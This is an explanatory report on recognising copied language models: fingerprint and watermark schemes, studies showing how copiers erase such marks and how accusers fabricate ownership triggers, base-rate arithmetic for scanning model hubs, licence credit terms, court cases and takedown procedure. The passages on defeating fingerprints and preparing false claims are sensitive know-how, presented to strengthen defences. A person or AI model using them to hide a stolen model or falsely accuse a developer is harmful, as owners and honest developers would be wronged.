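Comparing a detection method with a simple baseline shows whether a high score reflects a good method or an easy test. With 100 queries and a 5% false positive rate, nearly every method found every exact, quantized or fine-tuned copy, and so did the baseline. Models trained on the original's answers were harder to detect. When they learned only from the original's final labels, the baseline found 46% of them, while IPGuard, a more complicated method, found 12%. Godinot and colleagues also found that one of the benchmarks particularly suited SAC, the method that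 the benchmark's designers had introduced with it.

Detection methods also differ in how many queries they need. One required between 1,000 and 128,000, while another needed about 100. Most stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and a few got worse with more.

LeaFBench includes its own baseline, SEF, which averages embeddings of a model's answers. SEF had the lowest AUC, but at a 1% false positive rate it found more pairs of related models than TRAP or LLMmap. TRAP took about three hours to run on four models, while the tests on weights took less than a minute.

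### When the copier tries to hide

Fine-tuning and merging can erase a mark by accident, but a copier may also try to defeat the test. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) studied ten schemes for recognising a model through its answers, eight that plant a watermark and two that look for existing traits. They assumed that the copier has the weights, runs the API and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret random choices. They also assumed that the copier has no other model of equal quality, since someone who did would have little reason to copy this one.

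They defeated eight of the ten schemes completely, leaving none of the owner's test questions working. These included Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain&Hash and the method Nasery had helped design, which uses thousands of ordinary questions. They also made 94% of the questions fail for EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels, and 65% for a text watermark that Gloaguen's group had limited to one subject. The models usually kept more than 90% of their average score on four tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

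The results depend on how strictly the owner checks the answers. For a scheme called FPEdit, the failure rate fell from 100% to about 90% when the owner accepted the planted answer anywhere in the reply. For EditMF on a Llama model, it fell to about 70% when the owner asked each question in several wordings.

A detection method can also provide useful evidence when it fails most of the time. If an owner plants 16 facts about invented novels and 94% fail, about one survives, and an unrelated model would not have been trained on any of them. With the subject-specific watermark, about 35 of 100 answers still passed a test that unmarked answers should pass only 1% of the time. An owner could probably still recognise the model by combining the answers, although Nasery and colleagues warn that repeated questions could reveal which subject carries the mark.

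They trace the failures to four weaknesses. Seven schemes need the model to repeat a planted answer almost word for word. In five, the model is much more confident in its planted answers than in ordinary ones. Four use questions that no normal customer would ask. Some marks also leave statistical traces in answers that shouldn't have them. The health watermark, for example, showed up in about 35% of texts that began with a common word and had no medical prompt.

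They therefore advise designers to make test questions look like ordinary ones, keep planted answers from standing out in the model's probabilities, and accept more than an exact repetition when checking. Each mark should also be independent, so that discovering one doesn't expose the rest. The study covered chat models with up to about 8 billion weights. It did not include models that use tools or reason at length, or tests on weights.

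### What newer schemes assume about the copier

*iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), is designed for a thief who can read and change the weights, control the API, alter its answers and share any disclosed test prompts with accomplices. It keeps part of the secret outside the model:

1. A registration authority picks a random key, which defines an encoder that turns ordinary text into a coded form.
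2. The owner trains the model to turn coded text back into the original. The expected answer includes some redundancy, so that a judge can still read it if the thief changes parts of it.
3. In a dispute, the judge sends coded text to the suspect model and measures how closely the decoded answer matches the original text. The judge uses a different text in each dispute.

iSeal uses an encoder that the thief never gets. Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified all 12 of their test models after more than ten kinds of attack, some of which cut older schemes' success rate to zero. Its key has 32 hexadecimal characters, so the chance of two owners getting the same key is about 3 in 10³⁹. However, its coded prompts presumably look nothing like a customer's question, and the main security proof assumes a simple linear encoder.

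Other schemes use test questions that look ordinary. *SIF* (2026), designed for models that read pictures as well as text, assumes a thief who has the full weights, watches incoming queries and can replace suspicious answers. The owner looks for a statistical signal in the replies, which remained detectable after paraphrasing and changes to the sampling settings. PROSE also uses natural questions, but *The Shape of Ownership* notes that someone who watches many checks, or works out part of the hidden pattern, may learn to remove it.

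Whether detection succeeds can depend on how much the copier knows about the test prompts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* considers an attacker who has half of the owner's prompts. The attacker can erase the evidence tied to those prompts, but evidence spread over many prompts survives better. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about their TrFP method except the owner's private prompts. A copied model's similarity to the original stayed above the detection threshold on the private prompts but fell sharply on prompts the attacker knew.

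*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) suggests using two sets of prompts, a public one that anyone can check and a private one that the examiner changes over time, so that outsiders can repeat a test without the examiner exposing every prompt.

Some recent schemes have faced milder tests. KinGuard, which teaches a model about invented families, still worked perfectly after Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the characters in its prompts. Random deletions are much easier to withstand than a copier who knows what KinGuard checks for.

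### When the accuser is lying

Suppose a rival downloads Heron, the university's model from the earlier examples, fine-tunes a second watermark into the copy, and claims that the university stole the model. An examiner with both sets of files can see that the university's version lacks the second watermark, which suggests that the rival added it later. The rival could instead leave Heron unchanged, look for questions it already answers oddly, and claim to have planted them as triggers before the model's release. This claim is harder to refute because the university's own copy gives the same odd answers.

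A dated hash of the model and its triggers defeats both claims only if the rival couldn't have recorded working triggers for Heron before Heron existed. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that an accuser can prepare triggers for models that don't exist yet. Image classifiers trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, so a carefully altered picture can mislead many of them in the same way. The accuser records a set of such pictures with a date, waits for someone else to release a model, and claims to own it.

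The researchers tested false ownership claims against six schemes, both watermarks and fingerprints. For one watermark, unrelated models matched on at most 10% of genuine triggers and altered copies on at least 48%, so a judge might set the threshold halfway, at 29%. With dishonest triggers, an independent model with a different architecture and different training data matched on 94%. False claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three image datasets when thresholds were set halfway like this. Amazon's Rekognition service, which the researchers could only query, gave the accuser's answer for about 68% of the pictures, enough to pass even the strictest threshold in every scheme that counted matches.

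The accuser doesn't need a very accurate model. In one test, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to falsely claim ownership of one with 86%. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar failures in three other fingerprinting methods, where independent models came to appear about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did.

These results may not carry over directly to language models, because open-ended text allows many more possible answers than a picture label does. But dishonest accusers can exploit language model fingerprints too. For example, an accuser using REEF could choose the film reviews over the truthfulness questions. Zhang and colleagues also found input text that made Qwen1.5-7B look related to Llama 2 under HuRef, without changing either model.

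The detection method SELF uses only a model's weights, so there is no input text to choose. It compares properties of the attention weights that stay the same when someone reorders or rescales them. In the main tests, Llama 2's derivatives were at a distance of at most 23.3 from the original, and the seven unrelated models were at least 34.5 away. SELF was 99.6% accurate on part of LeaFBench, but its developers had chosen the distance threshold of 24 because it worked best on that same benchmark.

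### Who chooses the triggers and controls

Timestamps don't protect against triggers prepared in advance, so Liu and colleagues suggest that a neutral judge choose the triggers. For a watermark, the judge must choose them before the owner releases the model, even if no dispute ever arises. For most fingerprints, the judge can wait for a dispute, provided the owner has already recorded a dated hash of the model. iSeal's registration authority similarly assigns the key and the test texts.

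The judge can also test the accuser's triggers on control models known to be independent, and should reject the claim if the triggers match those models too. Publishing the controls would let outsiders repeat the check and help honest accusers avoid mistakes like the one over Solar Open. But a dishonest accuser could design triggers that match the suspect model and not the published controls, so the judge should keep some controls private. Each ruling still reveals some information about the private controls, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

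Control models are much less useful without timestamps. An accuser who studies the suspect's model first can make triggers that work only on that model, so every control will pass. This is another reason for developers to keep dated records of their own models.

Developers can also train models to resist misleading inputs, but this takes 3 to 30 times longer than ordinary training. In Liu and colleagues' test, it reduced the match with the false triggers from 94% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold in the example. It also lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

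A neutral examiner is just as important for tests on weights. Xiong and colleagues warn that someone could falsely accuse a competitor to get hold of its private weights.

### Scanning a whole hub

Honest accusers with a good test can still accuse many innocent people if they test enough models. If an owner tests 2 million unrelated models with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the test will wrongly flag about

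2,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 200

of them. At the 1% rate that many benchmarks use, it would flag 20,000.

Suppose the hub also has 50 real copies and the test finds 90% of them. At the 1 in 10,000 rate, the owner gets 45 correct matches and 200 false ones, so only 18% of the flagged models are copies (45/245). The same test is much more convincing for a model that the owner already had reason to suspect. If there was a 10% chance of copying before the test, a match raises it to

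(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 99.9%.

An owner can scan a hub and then run a second test on the flagged models. If the second test wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unrelated models and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the 200 false matches would fall to 0.2 on average. But the mistakes may not be independent, because both tests could wrongly match two models trained on similar data.

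Current benchmarks are too small to show that a method is accurate enough to scan 2 million models. If a test flags none of n independent unrelated pairs, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. TrFP flagged none of 672 unrelated pairs, so it could still make almost 9,000 false accusations in such a scan. To show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to test about 30,000 unrelated pairs without a false match, but LeaFBench has fewer than 2,000 pairs of any kind.

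## Licences, takedown notices and the law

Even a conclusive match between two models shows only where the weights came from. To get credit or a takedown, the owner must also identify a duty that the copier broke. That duty usually comes from the model's licence, which sets conditions for using, changing and sharing the files. Popular licences require less credit than many owners probably expect, and it is uncertain how far courts would enforce licence terms for weights.

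### What credit the licences require

The MIT licence requires only that people who pass on "copies or substantial portions" of the software include its copyright notice and the licence text. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* repeats this condition. The notice is typically a single line naming the rights holder in a text file. Nobody has to mention the original in the new model's name, model card or launch post. Someone could rename an MIT-licensed model, present it as their own work and still comply with the licence, as long as they left the text file in the folder.

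Apache 2.0 requires people who pass on a model to include the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. If the owner included a NOTICE file, derivatives must also carry its credits. Owners who want credit should therefore write that file before release.

Meta requires credit that is much more visible to users. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, anyone who passes on the model must include a copy of the agreement and a "Notice" file containing a fixed copyright sentence. They must also display "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. If they use Llama to create or improve another model and make it available, its name has to begin with "Llama". *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows that the first Llama 3 licence required "Llama 3" at the start of the name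 and that Meta shortened this to "Llama" in version 3.1. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the shorter form.

The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restricted such training, while later ones allow it with credit. Tests on a model's answers can't show whether its developer copied Llama's weights or distilled Llama, but Meta wouldn't have to prove which, because the licence requires the same name in both cases.

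Moonshot AI added one sentence to the MIT licence for Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer 2. The sentence, quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, requires a commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A coding tool with 1.1 million customers paying $20 a month would take in $22 million a month and have to show the name, even though it would have only about 1% of the users needed to pass the user threshold.

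Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 in July 2026. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The revenue limit for K2.5 was twelve times as high, and companies above it only had to display a name.

### Fine-tunes, merges and APIs

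The MIT and Apache conditions apply only when someone distributes a copy, so a company that fine-tunes a model for its own use doesn't have to credit the original. If it releases the fine-tuned model, it should keep the original notices, because the slightly changed weights still contain a substantial portion of the original.

Someone who publishes an adapter without the base model passes on none of the base model's weights, so the MIT licence's condition arguably doesn't apply. But the Llama licence's naming rule probably does apply to an adapter for a Llama model, because the developer used Llama to create it.

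Merges raise a similar doubt. The averaged weights may not match those of any parent, so a copier could argue that the merged file contains no portion of the original, even though every parent's training contributed to it. A careful uploader will keep the notices from all the parents. If the university had released Heron under the MIT licence, for example, the hobbyist could have released Quill under MIT too, but would still have had to include the university's copyright line. The Llama naming rule sets no minimum share, so it would apply even to a merge that was 5% Llama.

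The plain MIT and Apache 2.0 licences require no credit when a company offers a model only through an API, because customers receive no copy. Moonshot's extra sentence does require large businesses to give credit in this case, because it applies to use in a product. Meta's terms apply to making a model available as well as to distributing it.

| Licence | Released fine-tune | Released merge | API only |
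|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Copyright notice and licence text | The same, for each MIT parent | Nothing |
| Apache 2.0 | Licence, existing notices, marked changes | The same, for each Apache parent | Nothing |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Licence, "Notice" file, "Built with Llama", name starting with "Llama" | The same, whatever Llama's share | "Built with Llama", and the name for a derivative |
| Kimi K2.5 | MIT notices | MIT notices | "Kimi K2.5" in the interface, above either threshold |

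Kimi's display rule also applies to large commercial products that run a released fine-tune or merge.

### Why enforcement is uncertain

An open licence gives permission on certain conditions. If copyright covers the weights, someone who breaks the conditions loses that permission and infringes the copyright. If it doesn't, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the conditions matter mainly as a contract.

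Copyright may not cover model weights, because it protects human creative work and a training algorithm sets the weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a US appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The case concerned a picture that the applicant attributed entirely to a machine, so it doesn't settle whether weights qualify. Developers can argue that their choice of data, architecture and training settings makes them authors. Opponents can reply that developers made these choices to improve performance, not to express anything, and that nobody chose the individual numbers.

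In *Copyright-Related Legal Considerations for Large Language Model Weights*, Chang (2025) writes that most legal writing on language models deals with training data and outputs, and little of it covers weights. Shao (2025), in *欧盟人工智能大模型的知识产权保护路径及中国方案*, a study of EU law, argues that copyright doesn't suit large models. Shao thinks changes in the European Patent Office's examination standards may let patents cover them, but only for specific applications.

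European courts have considered model weights in lawsuits against AI developers over training data. In November 2025, a High Court judge in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained memorised song lyrics. Neither first-instance ruling decided whether a developer owns the copyright in a model's weights.

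A contract can bind people whether or not copyright applies, but only if they accepted it. Meta's download form gives it a record of who agreed to the Llama licence. If one of those users reposts the files without the form, the next person can download them without clicking to accept the licence. Meta would have a strong claim against the user who reposted the files, if it could identify them, and a weaker one against the person who downloaded the copy.

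Uploaders are also bound by the hub's own terms. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes a clause in which uploaders promise that they own what they post or have the right to post it. Its *User Content License to Hugging Face* adds that publishing a model gives every other user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use, reproduce and adapt it. Owners should therefore attach their own conditions before making a repository public, because without them a copier might rely on the hub's terms.

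Trade-secret law suits unreleased weights better. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (Wu and Zheng, 2026), a law firm's review of Chinese cases, notes that it covers many kinds of information, applies automatically and requires no disclosure. The review also warns that the limits of protection are unclear for AI systems, which combine many elements and whose workings are hard to see. In one case it covers, a company won protection for a recommendation algorithm that used existing models. This suggests that a secret fine-tune of a public model could also qualify.

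Trade secret protection depends on keeping the weights secret, so an owner who publishes them gives it up. After a leak, the owner may still have a claim against the person responsible, but it is much harder to argue that the weights are still secret once thousands of people have copies.

### Two cases from Beijing

Chinese courts have found a way to protect AI developers when copyright and trade-secret law don't help. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases from a Beijing party office (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), describes the first case, which concerned a dataset. A company recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 of them under an open licence. A competitor offered those 200 hours on its own site to attract registered users.

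The Beijing Internet Court found that the selection and arrangement of the recordings weren't original enough for copyright, and that the recordings were no longer secret because the owner had published them. The owner still won under unfair competition law. The court treated compliance with the open licence as an important sign of whether the competitor had behaved ethically, and awarded the owner 102,300 yuan, including costs. An appeal court upheld the decision.

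This is encouraging for owners who release weights because it gives an open licence some legal force without copyright. But the two companies were competitors, and it is less clear that the argument would work against a hobbyist who renames a model and earns nothing from it.

The second case was about the weights themselves. On June 15, 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that turns users' faces into manga characters. Fifty days later, Yiruike launched a similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan and won 1.5 million in damages plus 100,000 in costs. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the ruling, which protected the model's structure and parameters (its weights) under unfair-competition law but not copyright law, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports.

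The courts relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Yiruike had probably had access to Douyin's model.
- The two effects produced similar images, including similar flaws.
- Technical experts found that the models closely matched in structure, resolution, activation functions and the data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images.
- Yiruike said that another company had developed its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the design, training data or tuning.

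The match in the convolutional layers is probably the most important technical finding. Independent developers often choose the same activation function or resolution, but they are unlikely to end up with the same weights. The shared flaws are informative for the same reason as the shared mistakes on the bamboo slips. The published accounts don't include a false positive rate or a comparison with unrelated models, so they don't show the statistical strength of the match.

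Yiruike's lack of development records also counted heavily against it. The appeal court found it highly probable that the company had used Douyin's model and held that, without contrary evidence, Yiruike had to bear the consequences, according to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). An honest developer with poor records could lose a case under the same reasoning, especially if the accuser's comparison was as misleading as the one in the Solar dispute.

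Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Douyin used a watermark, so the case gives no direct guidance on how a court would treat one. An owner who relied on a watermark would presumably have to explain how often it appears by chance and prove that they planted it before the dispute.

China's Supreme People's Court included the Douyin case in a list of typical cases in September 2025. The court publishes such lists to make rulings by different courts more consistent.

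Some scholars want stronger protection. Liao (2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, argues that the law should treat weights as a distinct kind of property, because developers invest heavily in them and can control them. Shao wants a future Chinese AI law to define developers' rights and their limits. A property right could let the owner take legal action against someone who accepted no contract and isn't a competitor.

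The commentary on the Douyin case in the Beijing collection is more cautious, saying that unfair-competition law is no "universal key" for protecting new technology and that courts should accept similarities that come from public research or lawful improvements. That caution matters even more for a property right, which would give mistaken accusers more power over independent developers.

### How a takedown works

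Most owners will try a takedown notice long before they consider a lawsuit. Suppose someone uploads Heron to Hugging Face as "Egret" and removes every mention of the university. The university could proceed like this:

1. It asks the uploader to add the missing credit. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* recommends contacting the user first. (The DMCA is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which sets the procedure.)
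2. If that fails, the university sends Hugging Face a notice identifying Heron and the copy. Ai2's *DMCA Policy*, from another research organisation that hosts models, lists what a notice must contain. The sender gives contact details, states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises the use, and confirms that the information is accurate. The sender also declares, under penalty of perjury, that they may act for the owner of an exclusive right.
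3. Hugging Face checks that the notice meets the legal requirements and isn't abusive. If it passes, Hugging Face informs the uploader and disables the copy.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the takedown was a mistake.
5. If the counter-notice is valid, Hugging Face tells the university, which then has 14 US business days, or nearly three weeks, to take legal action and keep the copy offline.

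Hugging Face's content policy sets out the takedown steps but gives no deadline for acting on a notice or for restoring a model after a successful counter-notice, according to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, which quotes the policy. GitHub restores content 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the copyright owner sues, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*.

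Claiming an exclusive right is the difficult part for the university, which may have no such right in Heron's weights if copyright doesn't cover weights. Its claim is safer if the uploader also copied the code or the model card, as DeepNight apparently did with Upstage's, because people wrote those. If the uploader rewrites both, the university can base its claim only on the weights.

GitHub accepts DMCA notices only for copyrighted works. Hugging Face invites complaints about any infringement of "intellectual property rights", though its procedure follows copyright law. Its policy also bans content that infringes these rights, as ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* notes. Hugging Face can remove such content or close the uploader's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

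This procedure covers an uncredited copy only if leaving out the credit infringes the owner's rights. If Heron had an MIT licence and Egret's uploader kept the licence file, the university would have little basis for a notice. It could still post on Egret's discussion page, as Mistral's chief executive did on Miqu's.

Hugging Face publishes some of the complaints it receives. Its *takedown notices* lists 15 from June 2022 to July 2024, including Meta's notice over LLaMA, dated March 6, 2023, and others from the image-generator companies Stability AI and NovelAI. Several came from organisations outside AI, such as the New York Times and the Pokémon Company, so the list is weak evidence of how often model owners complain about copied weights.

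Hugging Face told an uploader, in a message titled *DMCA takedown notice* on the repository's discussion page, that it has to remove access when it receives a notice, and explained how to send a counter-notice. It did not discuss whether the complaint was correct. Evidence of copying, such as a p-value or a list of shared mistakes, may therefore be more useful for persuading the uploader, or later a court, than for getting the model taken down.

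A mistaken notice can take an honest developer's model offline for weeks. US law allows people to claim damages from someone who knowingly sends a false notice, but this doesn't cover an accuser who sincerely trusts a bad test. If Hugging Face rejects their complaint, users in the EU can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, and Hugging Face has committed to taking part, according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*.
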